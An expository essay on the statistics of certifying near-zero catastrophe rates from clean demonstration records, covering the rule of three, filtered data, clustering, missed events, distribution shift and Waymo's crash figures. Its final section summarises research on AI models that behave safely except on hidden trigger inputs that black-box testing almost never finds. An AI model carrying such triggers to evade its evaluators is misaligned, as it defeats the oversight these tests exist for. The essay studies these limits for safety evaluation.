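# Finite-sample limits on learning and certifying near-zero catastrophe rates from human demonstrations

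## Demonstrations, catastrophes and the two rates in question

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns behaviour from records of someone else acting. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes it as learning from demonstrations in a sequential task without reward feedback, so the learner sees what an expert did at each point but never receives a score. Engineers use it for behaviour that people can perform but cannot easily specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots. Imitation also looks like a route to safety, because a machine that acts as careful people do ought to be about as safe as they are. However, the actions that matter most for safety hardly ever appear in the records.

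A company wants to automate the work of an administrator who keeps its servers from running out of disk space. For a year it records each alert as a pair: the situation (for example, a server is 96% full, mostly with old log files, and last night's backup succeeded) and the action the administrator took (she compressed the old logs). A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in every situation. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to these records by adjusting a model to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. If the administrator compressed the logs on 70 of 100 identical alerts and deleted them on the other 30, the best-fitting policy compresses with probability 0.7 and deletes with probability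 0.3. The sum has no term for situations that never came up, so the policy's choices in them depend on how the model generalises from similar entries.

The administrator is the demonstrator, the human (or group of humans) whose recorded behaviour serves as training data. The fitted model is the imitator.

Most mistakes in this job can be repaired, but deleting the only copy of the customer database cannot. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event that nobody is willing to accept even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In his model, an "oracle" decides which events count by reading the transcript of a whole episode. For a weak system, a human analyst can fill this role. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive to a human, so Christiano would then give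 the role to a team of humans and AI more competent than the system being judged. The oracle marks a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in response to observations that people could fairly expect it to handle, so a disk that fails by itself doesn't count. In the server example, the judge is a senior engineer who reads the full log of each shift afterwards. The rates also exclude any harm that this engineer would overlook.

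### Two rates

The demonstrator's rate, h, is the probability that a demonstration contains a catastrophic action. The imitator's rate, g, is the probability that a run of the imitator contains a catastrophic action under the conditions in which people use it. The same judge decides which actions are catastrophic in both cases. Either rate can be near zero while the other is not, even though the imitator is meant to copy the demonstrator.

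Suppose the administrator would never delete a database that has no backup, so that h is zero. In the logged year every backup succeeded, and the log therefore contains no example of what she does when one fails. From the entries the model picks up a habit of deleting large, old files when space runs short. On the first night without a backup, the largest old file is the database. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a general reason to expect this. An imitator that weighs hypotheses about the demonstrator by Bayes' rule must, in a novel situation, leave some probability on actions that the demonstrator would never take, because it does not know enough to rule them out. More data shrinks the problem slowly. They point to developers of self-driving cars, who keep meeting unprecedented road conditions in spite of enormous datasets. (Statisticians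 call the total probability of whatever can occur but is absent from a sample its missing mass.)

Even a perfect copy can have a much higher catastrophe rate than the original if the conditions change. Suppose a less careful administrator deletes the database on half of the nights when there is no backup. If such nights come once in 10,000 shifts, her rate h is one in 20,000. If an exact copy of her works at a data centre where one backup in ten fails, the copy's rate g is one in 20.

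The imitator's catastrophe rate g can also be lower than the demonstrator's rate h. Suppose an administrator accidentally wipes a live database about once in 1,000 shifts, and that in every situation where she makes this mistake, it is far less common than the correct action. A model that always takes the most probable action will not repeat the mistake. It no longer reproduces her distribution of actions, which is an improvement for this purpose. Denying the imitator write access to the database would also lower g without changing h.

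In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded a simulated robot crossing one cluttered room, separated the runs that reached the goal from those that ended in a collision, and cloned a policy from the successful runs alone. They tested the clone on 50 tasks in that room and 50 in each of two others, and ran the full set three times. It collided in 13.11% of runs overall, in 5.33% in the room that had supplied the data, and in 30.67% in the hardest room. Simulated collisions are not catastrophes, and the demonstrator was a trained policy rather than a person, so the figures do not carry over to grave harm by policies trained on human demonstrations. They do show that a policy trained only on collision-free data can still collide regularly, even in the room the data came from.

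### Units of counting

The size of a collision rate depends on the unit it is measured in. The robot in that experiment chose an action five times a second, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps, or 40 seconds. The table converts the robot's collision rate in the familiar room into other units, assuming that every episode runs to full length and that an eight-hour day holds 720 episodes. The last column converts a much smaller rate in the same way.

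| Unit | Clone tested by Wang and colleagues, familiar room | A system with a rate of one in a million per step |
|---|---|---|
| One step | about 0.027% | 0.0001% |
| One episode of 200 steps | 5.33% | about 0.02% |
| One day of 720 episodes | about 38 collisions expected | about 13% chance of at least one event |

If each of k independent units has probability p of an event, the chance of at least one event is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is close to kp when kp is small. Even when the units are not independent, kp is an upper bound. A rate of "one in a million" per step and a 13% chance per day may therefore describe the same machine.

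Developers often measure an imitator's errors step by step on situations from the demonstrator's records. But one early mistake can carry the policy into situations the expert never entered, and it may not recover before the episode ends. Rajaraman and colleagues restate Ross and Bagnell's 2010 bound, under which a policy that errs with probability ε per step on the expert's situations can lose on the order of εT² units of reward over an episode of T steps. Multiplying the error rate by the number of steps would suggest a loss of only εT. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in 10,000, εT is 0.02 and εT² is 4. The bound concerns lost reward rather than catastrophe, but g can't be calculated by multiplying a per-step score on recorded situations either. *Physical AI* makes the related point that developers need to run the full task as well as check the fit.

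The unit from here on is the episode, which is one task from start to finish, such as one shift for the server administrator. A demonstration is an episode in which the human acts, and a run is an episode in which the imitator acts. The letter n stands for the number of independent demonstrations or test runs, and N for the number of runs in deployment. A clean record is a set of n demonstrations or test runs with no catastrophic action.

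### Why demonstrations contain no catastrophes

One reason is that catastrophes are rare. If h is one in 100,000, then 1,000 demonstrations will form a clean record 99% of the time. The people who record demonstrations are usually competent and often trained for the job, so h is likely to be small. A clean record in this case does provide evidence about h, but 1,000 demonstrations are too few to distinguish a rate of one in 100,000 from zero.

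Another is filtering, in which someone removes the bad episodes before training, as Wang and colleagues did. There is a sound engineering reason to do this, since a record of a crash contains no action worth copying. When they trained the same algorithm on a mix of successes and collisions, its collision rate was 14.80%, against 12.33% when they trained it on successes only. But filtering also removes the evidence of how often the demonstrator crashes. The filtered data would contain no collisions whether the original policy had crashed in one run out of ten or in none, so the number of remaining episodes can't be used to estimate h unless someone also reports how many were removed.

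The record may also be clean because the demonstrator never had the chance to do harm. A hazardous situation is a recognisable situation in which a catastrophic action is available and could plausibly be taken. If no backup failed during the logged year, the administrator never faced such a situation, and the record doesn't show what she would have done. Sometimes this is due to luck or permissions, but often it is because careful people avoid hazardous situations. Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, studied this in a small grid world with a cliff along one side, where the best policy near the cliff is to move with more care and often to step away from it. They first tried to infer an expert's reward from 10,000 simulated episodes, using a standard method that had no measure of care. The method located the cliff but massively underestimated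 the penalty for falling off it, because the demonstrations showed that the expert avoided the edge but very little about how bad a fall would be. When the expert could give up some reward for extra care and the learner could see how much was given up, ten episodes played by a human were enough to reveal that the penalty was severe, though the estimates were noisy. This result is encouraging, but the world had only 24 squares and the player entered the degree of care by hand. They leave it to future work to infer care from ordinary behaviour, such as an operator slowing a machine down near a person.

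A real dataset can be clean for all of these reasons at once, and it may be impossible to tell from the entries which ones apply. The administrator's log looks the same whether she is scrupulous, her manager deleted the entries about an accident, or the backups happened to work.

### Why near zero may not be near enough

A rate of one in a million per run is probably negligible for a single administrator's replacement, but over N = 1,000,000,000 runs it gives about 1,000 catastrophic actions. Deployments of that size exist. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that people were sending the chatbot over 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, or a billion in under ten hours. CTV News's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, was claiming more than a billion active users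 across its products by the end of July 2026. Most messages offer no opening for a catastrophic action, and a message is a smaller unit than a shift of work, so these counts indicate only the order of magnitude of N.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. The paper gives the chance of at least one bad output over a deployment as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N), where pᵢ is the probability of the behaviour on the i-th query. If every pᵢ is one in a million and N is a billion, at least one bad output is virtually certain. Keeping the expected number of bad outputs below one over those billion queries would require a rate under one in a billion.

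### Learning a low rate and certifying one

Learning a low rate means producing an imitator whose g is low. Certifying a rate means stating an upper bound on it using a procedure that is wrong with probability at most α, whatever the true rate. When α is 5%, the result is a 95% confidence bound. If a hundred companies each applied the procedure to a separate record, on average no more than about five would state a bound below their true rate. This guarantee covers the procedure and does not mean that the rate behind one particular record has a 95% chance of lying below its bound, a claim that would require a prior belief about the rate. For a record with no catastrophes, the best-known bound of this kind is the rule of three, about 3/n.

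Such bounds usually assume that trials are independent and share one underlying rate. A thousand shifts under a single backup system may not meet these assumptions, since one undetected fault in that system would put weeks of shifts at risk. Some work does not divide into repeatable trials at all. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) observe that earlier imitation theory assumes episodes that restart, and they give the example of a sales representative, who cannot restart a relationship with a client.

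Their own imitator learned to avoid catastrophe in a test that gives little evidence about its catastrophe rate. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. In a toy simulation, it took over from a travel agent whose three clients quit once the recommendations clearly stray from their tastes. It asked for help at about 487 of 32,768 time steps, and no client quit in 20 runs. This is weak evidence about the rate because an imitator that lost a client in one run out of ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without a loss. They also prove a bound on the probability of an event under the imitator when the event is improbable under the demonstrator. The bound requires that the demonstrator's policy belong to a known, countable class of candidates,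 and it depends on h, which must be established by other means.

A program can also be certified without having learned anything. For example, one that forwards every disk alert to a human has a g of zero, and an engineer can confirm this by reading the code.

Christiano writes in *Learning with catastrophes* that traditional machine learning typically cannot reliably avoid catastrophic behaviour without strong statistical assumptions. His model needs much weaker assumptions because the learner can query the oracle about any transcript during training, including invented ones. A learner that has only recorded demonstrations cannot do this, so the questions are how small an h anyone can certify from n demonstrations with no catastrophic action, how small a g the learner can reach or certify, and what further assumption or measurement would be needed to lower either figure.

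## What a record with no catastrophes shows

Suppose the company has a clean record of n shifts, and the senior engineer has read every log. If the shifts are independent and each has the same probability h of a catastrophe, all n are clean with probability (1 − h)^n. For n = 1,000, that probability is 90% if h is one in 10,000, 37% if h is one in 1,000, and about one in 23,000 if h is one in 100. A clean record of this length is therefore strong evidence against a rate as high as one in 100, but it barely helps distinguish a rate of one in 10,000 from zero.

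### The exact bound and the rule of three

To get an upper bound from this, choose an acceptable probability of error α and find the rate u at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

(1 − u)^n = α, so 1 − u = α^(1/n), and u = 1 − α^(1/n).

An engineer who states the bound u after a clean record is wrong only if the true rate is above u and the record is still clean. The choice of u keeps the probability of this below α. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* derives the same bound for the risk of an adverse event in a small clinical study.

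The simpler formula comes from taking logarithms, which gives n ln(1 − u) = ln α. When u is small, ln(1 − u) is close to −u, so u is close to −ln(α)/n. The numerator, −ln(α), is 2.996 for 95% confidence, which rounds to 3, and 4.605 for 99% confidence. The table gives the bounds as catastrophes per million demonstrations.

| Clean demonstrations, n | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three, 3/n | Exact 99% bound |
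|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,991 | 3,000 | 4,595 |
| 10,000 | 299.5 | 300 | 460.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.996 | 3 | 4.605 |

The approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound, so it is conservative. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% at the same bound takes about 54% more demonstrations, while reducing the bound to a tenth at the same confidence takes ten times as many. No valid procedure can give a materially lower bound from the same record at the same confidence without a further assumption.

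The usual source for the rule is *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in the medical journal JAMA in 1983. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to evidence on drug safety, the idea was first discussed in the medical literature in 1975, and its origin is unknown.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, restated the rule for surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for new keyhole operations. They recommend 3/n for n above 30, though even at n = 20 it gives 15% where the exact bound is 14%. They collected published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that cost a patient a limb or their life. The upper bound on the risk of such an injury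 ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest.

The same bound is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion that also covers records with some events in them. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this interval to decide whether a buyer should accept a control policy from a vendor who won't reveal how it works. The buyer runs the policy for n independent episodes in a simulator and counts the failures, k. The upper bound on the failure rate is the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When k = 0, the distribution's probability below x is 1 − (1 − x)^n, and setting this equal to 1 − α gives the earlier bound, u = 1 − α^(1/n). With one, two or three failures, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n, 6.3/n or 7.8/n, respectively.

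GS and colleagues reject the more familiar interval based on the normal distribution because it is unreliable near zero. After a clean record it has zero width, which wrongly implies that failure is impossible. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval is safe, but it reserves half of α for a lower limit that is zero anyway, so its 95% upper limit after a clean record is about 3.7/n. Two analysts can therefore correctly report different "95% bounds" from the same data if one uses a one-sided bound and the other a two-sided interval.

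GS and colleagues use a failure rate of 5% as one example threshold. Certifying it at 95% confidence takes 59 clean runs. Certifying a rate of one in a million would take about three million, so a method that is practical for ordinary reliability becomes very hard to use for catastrophes.

### What the bound does not mean

The bound 3/n is the upper end of the range of rates consistent with a clean record, not an estimate of h. The lower h is, the more likely a clean record becomes. A clean record of a million demonstrations has a 5% chance if h is three in a million, a 37% chance if h is one in a million, and a 90% chance if h is one in ten million, and it is certain if h is zero. If one administrator has 1,000 clean shifts and another has 10,000, the first has a bound ten times higher, but this is not evidence that the first is more dangerous.

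*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that when several bounds are treated as estimates and combined, their pessimism compounds beyond the intended 5%. Suppose 10,000 clean demonstrations cover ten kinds of alert, with 1,000 of each. The bound for each kind is 3/1,000, so averaging the ten gives 3/1,000 for the whole job. Pooling the demonstrations gives a bound of 3/10,000. The average is ten times too high because it assumes that all ten kinds of alert are at their worst plausible rate at once.

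The 95% bound depends only on the number of clean demonstrations, so it also doesn't give the probability that h lies below it. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 clean demonstrations, but the administrators at one of them had no permission to delete anything. The bound is 0.3% for both, yet nobody would conclude that there is a 5% chance that the locked-out administrators delete databases more than 0.3% of the time. Knowledge of the permissions belongs in a prior belief about h. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating such a belief candidly and warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later decisions.

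### From the record to the deployment

Suppose, generously, that an imitator copies the demonstrator perfectly and works in the same conditions, so that g equals h. The expected number of catastrophes in N runs is then at most about 3N/n. After a million clean demonstrations, h could still be three in a million, which would mean about 3,000 catastrophes in a billion runs. After only 10,000 clean demonstrations, there could be about 300,000. The bound depends on the ratio of N to n, so even a very large record can be small relative to the deployment.

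A deployment may be unsafe even if it is no longer than the record. If h equals the 95% bound u, another n runs have a 95% chance of containing at least one catastrophe, because (1 − u)^n = 0.05. Showing with 95% confidence that the expected number of catastrophes over N runs is at most one takes about 3N clean demonstrations. Showing with the same confidence that the chance of any catastrophe is at most 5% takes about 58N, because h must then satisfy (1 − h)^N ≥ 0.95, and ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) is about 58.4. For a billion runs, that is about 58 billion demonstrations.

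These figures hold if nobody removed the bad episodes, the demonstrations are independent, the judge misses no catastrophes, and the deployment resembles the record. Real records can fail each of these conditions, and the size of the resulting error varies a great deal.

### When someone has removed the bad episodes

If a curator deletes every catastrophic episode, as Wang and colleagues did with the robot's collisions, the probability of a clean record is 1 instead of (1 − h)^n, so the only valid upper bound on h is 100%, however large the dataset.

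The bound is easy to correct if the curator counted the catastrophic episodes that were removed. If three were removed from an original 10,000, then k is 3 and the 95% bound is about 7.8 in 10,000. The correction is harder when episodes are dropped for reasons nominally unrelated to safety. Suppose that the company recorded slightly over a million shifts and dropped 2% of them because the logs were incomplete. If nobody examined those shifts, every one of them might have contained a catastrophe, so the bound on h cannot fall below 2%. This is more than 6,000 times the bound of three in a million that the remaining shifts appear to support. A catastrophe can also be the reason a log is incomplete, since an administrator who wipes the wrong disk may well wipe the log too.

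*Missing data as data* makes the same distinction with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents report that they have had no burglary, burglary is probably rare there. If only 10% report this and the rest are silent, the conclusion is much weaker. Both conclusions depend on people reporting truthfully. For the server company, the safest policy is to have the engineer investigate each incomplete shift and count it as a catastrophe if she can't establish what happened. GS and colleagues take a similar precaution in their simulator by counting an episode as a failure if the policy breaks a safety limit or does not complete its task, so a policy can't get a good safety score by ending its episodes early.

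### A million demonstrations from a hundred people

Demonstrations by the same person are rarely independent. An administrator who has misunderstood how backups work will carry the misunderstanding from one shift to the next. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering reduces the effective size of a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of demonstrations per person and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two demonstrations by the same person. If ρ is 0, one catastrophe by a person is no sign that they will cause another. If ρ is 1, a person who causes a catastrophe once does so every time.

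Suppose 100 administrators each supplied 10,000 demonstrations, a million in all, and ρ is only 0.01. The design effect is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, so the effective n is a million divided by 101, or about 9,900. The 95% upper bound on the catastrophe rate rises from three in a million to about 300 in a million, which over a billion runs raises the bound on expected catastrophes from 3,000 to about 300,000.

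The loss comes from having only 100 administrators in the record. Suppose that most administrators would never delete an unbacked-up database, but a few reckless ones would do it about once in every 100 shifts, which gives a ρ of roughly 0.01. A reckless administrator would almost certainly cause at least one catastrophe in 10,000 shifts, so the clean record shows that none of these 100 people is reckless. By the rule of three, however, about 3% of the profession they came from could still be reckless. If 3% of administrators cause a catastrophe in 1% of their shifts, the overall rate is 0.03%, or 300 in a million, the same figure as before.

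More recordings of the same people would barely help, because the effective n in this example cannot exceed 100/0.01, or 10,000, however large m becomes. Recruiting another 100 administrators would roughly double the effective n. The bound of 3/100 also depends on each person's record being long and varied enough to reveal whether they would ever delete the database. Someone who would do so only in a situation that never came up in their 10,000 shifts has the same clean record as a careful colleague, so the share of people who would ever do it might be higher than 3%.

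The calculation is approximate for two reasons. The design effect describes the variance of an estimated average, so applying it to a record with no events is a rule of thumb. A record with no catastrophes also can't be used to estimate ρ, because every outcome in it is the same. An analyst has to estimate ρ from lesser mistakes, such as deleting a file that a backup could restore, and assume that catastrophes cluster similarly.

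Whether clustering by person matters depends on the claim. If a company wants to bound the average rate of these 100 people, and each person's shifts are independent, the bound of three in a million stands. Clustering weakens the bound when the company treats the 100 as a sample of administrators in general. Dependence caused by shared circumstances, such as a single backup system, is harder to remove. GS and colleagues can reset their simulator to a fresh random state before each episode, but no one can reset an administrator or her company this way.

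### Catastrophes that the judge misses

The senior engineer can't read a million logs closely, so a junior colleague or a program will screen them and pass on the suspicious ones. If the screen catches a share s of the catastrophes that she would recognise, a clean result bounds s × h, and the 95% bound on h becomes 3/(sn). A screen that catches half of them doubles the bound, and one that catches a tenth multiplies it by ten. If the screen always misses some kind of catastrophe, the record puts no bound on the rate of that kind.

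The company can measure s by planting invented catastrophes among the real logs. If the screen finds all 60 planted cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 5% on the share it misses. The bound on h then rises slightly, to about 3.2/n. The combined confidence is 90%, because either bound might be wrong. The test is useful only if the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones, and it can only include kinds of catastrophe that somebody has already imagined.

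Some harm also takes time to appear. A deleted archive may go unnoticed until an auditor asks for it two years later. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence about medical harms, recommends that readers of any report of zero events ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If a company reviews each shift the next morning, a clean record shows only that no damage was visible by then.

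### When conditions change

The bound still holds for the average risk when the risk varies between independent shifts, because a clean record is then no more probable than it would be at a constant rate with the same average. However, that average depends on the mix of situations in the record, and a deployment may have a different mix.

Suppose an administrator can cause a catastrophe only on hazardous shifts, when the backup has failed. In a record of a million clean shifts, one in 10,000 was hazardous. That is about 100 shifts, so the rule of three can bound the chance of a catastrophe on a hazardous shift no lower than about 3%. At a data centre where one backup in ten fails, the bound on her rate per shift is 3% of a tenth, or three in 1,000. This is 1,000 times the original bound of three in a million, because hazardous shifts are 1,000 times as common.

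This correction is possible whenever we know how much more often each hazardous situation will arise in deployment than in the record. It can't be made for a situation that never arose in the record, because there are no data on that situation to reweight.

### Driving as a test case

Americans drive nearly three trillion miles a year, so driving supplies far more trials than most activities a machine might imitate. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The record here is of the machine's own driving, so the bound applies to the machine's rate rather than a demonstrator's. They treated each mile as a trial and solved the same equation for n. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US. To show with 95% confidence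 that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

They also considered a fleet that does cause deaths. If its death rate equaled the human rate, an analyst would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate it to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same 100 cars. The human rate is known precisely only because so many people have died on the roads. Even a fleet shown to match that rate would be far from a near-zero rate. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it would still have more than 30,000 deaths a year if it drove all the miles driven in the United States.

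When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance they called for. If nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate.

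The record does include a fatal collision, though. In September 2025, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a report on tucson.com, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. A judge who counts only deaths caused by the robotaxi's own driving might well exclude this one, but the national figure includes deaths regardless of fault. If this death counts and is the only one, the bound rises to about 1.75 per 100 million miles. The comparison is also imperfect because a crash between two cars adds the mileage of both to the national total, while only the robotaxi's own miles count towards its record. Waymo says it has not driven enough to reach statistical significance on deaths, and it does not report them as a separate category.

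Waymo reports crashes that cause serious injury or death. Across all its cities, the rate is 0.01 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers on comparable streets. Three cities have had no such crashes, so the rule of three applies to them directly. The table uses Waymo's mileage and human benchmarks, and the bounds are calculated from the mileage.

| City | Driverless miles, no serious crashes | 95% upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles |
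|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo lists the reduction as 100% in all three cities. The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The bound is only just below the benchmark in Austin, and it is above the benchmark in Atlanta. Human drivers with the benchmark rate would have had about a 15% chance of covering the Atlanta miles without a serious crash. Much less driving is enough to compare rates of common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

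The conditions from the earlier examples also apply to Waymo's record. Waymo identifies serious injuries from police reports and records the severity as unknown if it can't obtain a report in time, so it may miss some. Its comparison excludes freeways, where it has driven little, and covers only surface streets in cities that don't get much snow. The 271.3 million miles therefore don't provide a bound on its rate of serious crashes on icy freeways.

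Koopman raises a further problem in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list on system safety. Every software update or change in the cars' operating environment may invalidate the experience gathered before it. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, and replies that researchers commonly do this for other safety technology and that splitting the data would reduce its statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring past performance, but using the pooled figure to bound the next release's death rate requires assuming that the new software is no more dangerous than the old. Without that assumption, the count restarts with each release. A release that had driven 10 million miles without a death would then have a 95% upper bound of about 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 25 times the human rate.

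## Why no test does better without further assumptions

The bound of 3/n comes from a simple test that uses only whether the record contains a catastrophe. Without further assumptions about the demonstrator, no statistical method can establish a much lower rate from the same record. This holds even for a large model trained on all the other details in a million shift logs, such as how an administrator checks her backups, how often she hesitates before deleting a file and what she does when a command fails.

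### Two administrators with the same record

Suppose Anna and Beth work the same n shifts. Anna's rate of catastrophic actions is zero. Beth makes every choice Anna makes, except that on each shift there is an independent probability ε that she deletes the only copy of the customer database without warning. Their records are identical if Beth never does this, which has probability (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million and n is 10,000, this probability is about 99%.

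The total variation distance between two sources of data is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if nobody could tell the sources apart and 1 if someone always could. For Anna's and Beth's records, it is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^n. It is at least that large because the probability that the record contains a catastrophe is 0 for Anna and 1 − (1 − ε)^n for Beth, and it is no larger because the records differ only if Beth lapses.

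A test is any rule for reading a record and deciding whether to pass the demonstrator. Suppose that a test passes Anna with probability 1 − β and wrongly passes Beth with probability at most α. Passing is itself an event, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than the total variation distance:

(1 − β) − α ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

It follows that (1 − ε)^n ≤ α + β, and taking logarithms gives the shortest record that any such test can use:

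n ≥ ln(1/(α + β)) / (−ln(1 − ε)).

When ε is small, the denominator is close to ε. A test that always passes Anna and passes Beth at most 5% of the time therefore needs about 3/ε shifts, or three million if ε is one in a million. The simple test that passes every clean record needs exactly this many, so no other test can meet these requirements with fewer. The same limit applies to methods for stating upper bounds on the rate, because any such method becomes a test if the analyst passes a demonstrator whenever the bound is below ε.

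A method can give a bound below 3/n if it is allowed to fail some safe demonstrators. In the extreme case, an analyst could ignore the record, declare a rate of zero at random 5% of the time, and otherwise state a bound of 100%. This procedure is valid at 95% confidence but useless, and less extreme versions gain little. Beth's clean records look just like Anna's, so a test that passes Anna with probability 1 − β must pass Beth with probability at least (1 − β)(1 − ε)^n. Keeping Beth's probability of passing at or below α therefore requires n ≥ ln((1 − β)/α) / (−ln(1 − ε)). Even a test that failed half of all perfectly safe administrators would need 2.3 million shifts.

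This form of argument is standard in statistics. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) bases it on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that any test sometimes makes mistakes unless the two sources have almost no outcomes in common. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses a similar pair to study how many outputs are needed to notice that a provider has changed the language model behind its service. In that pair, one version sometimes produces a second word and the other never does.

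### One event refutes a rate of zero, but no record certifies it

A single catastrophe in the record shows that the demonstrator's rate is above zero, provided that the judge is right about it. No clean record can show that the rate is zero. For any record length n, a demonstrator with a rate of one in 100n would have a clean record about 99% of the time.

Since ε can be as small as we like, a test that wrongly certifies a rate of zero at most 5% of the time can also certify Anna at most 5% of the time, which is no better than handing out certificates at random 5% of the time.

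### The evidence in a clean record

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed data under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A clean record of n shifts has probability (1 − ε)^n if the administrator is Beth and 1 if she is Anna, so the ratio is (1 − ε)^n. Multiplying the prior odds that she is Beth by this ratio gives the new odds. Analysts often measure evidence in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so one bit halves or doubles the odds. The table shows the evidence for ε = 10⁻⁶, and its last column gives the probability that the administrator is Beth, starting from 50%.

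| Clean shifts, n | Likelihood ratio | Evidence against Beth | Probability that she is Beth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.014 bits | 49.75% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.37 | 1.44 bits | 26.9% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.05 | 4.33 bits | 4.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000045 | 14.4 bits | 0.005% |

Ten thousand clean shifts provide 0.014 bits of evidence against Beth, but would provide 14.4 bits against an administrator with a rate of one in 1,000.

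### Larger models and better-chosen trials

The proof doesn't restrict how the test works, so the test could be a neural network of any size that reads every keystroke. If Anna's and Beth's records are identical, anything computed from them is also identical, including an imitator trained on them.

A model might do better by assuming that people who delete databases are also careless in other ways it can detect. This assumption is probably true, and Beth may seem contrived because of it, but a record without catastrophes can't confirm it. A large model might have learned the connection from accident reports written elsewhere. The improvement would then come from the extra data and the assumption that this administrator resembles the people in the reports.

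Choosing the trials doesn't help either if they all have the same rate. Suppose the company can decide which of Beth's shifts to log next. Whichever it picks, the shift is clean with probability 1 − ε. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) gives a general formula for the expected evidence when a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. For each option, the formula multiplies the expected number of trials by the average evidence from one trial, then adds up the results. If every option provides the same evidence per trial, only the total number of trials matters.

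Deciding during testing when to stop does not shorten the test for Anna either. In *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025) prove a lower limit on the average number of trials for tests that may stop at any time and have at most probability α of ever wrongly passing a demonstrator. The limit is ln(1/α) divided by the average evidence per trial, measured with natural logarithms. Each of Anna's clean shifts provides −ln(1 − ε), so she still needs about three million shifts on average. Flexible stopping does shorten the test for Beth, which can end at her first catastrophe. But an engineer who restarts the count after each catastrophe will eventually get a clean run of three million shifts from Beth too, and 3/n is not a valid bound for a run found in this way.

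People who test an AI model have more freedom because they can write their own inputs. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers a model that is safe except on a hidden set of trigger inputs. If each input has the same probability ε of being a trigger, m queries find one with probability at most mε, however the tester chooses them. Until a query hits a trigger, the model's answers are the same as a safe model's, so they don't help the tester find one.

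Srivastava also considers triggers that have probability ε in testing but δ in deployment, as snow might for a car tested mostly in dry weather. With m random test inputs, no method of estimating the deployment risk can keep its expected error below (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for both the safe and the unsafe model, where L is the difference between the models' expected losses on a trigger. For ε = 10⁻⁶ and m = 10,000, this bound is almost a quarter of δL, the difference between the models' deployment risks. These are worst-case results, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply typical trained models contain such triggers.

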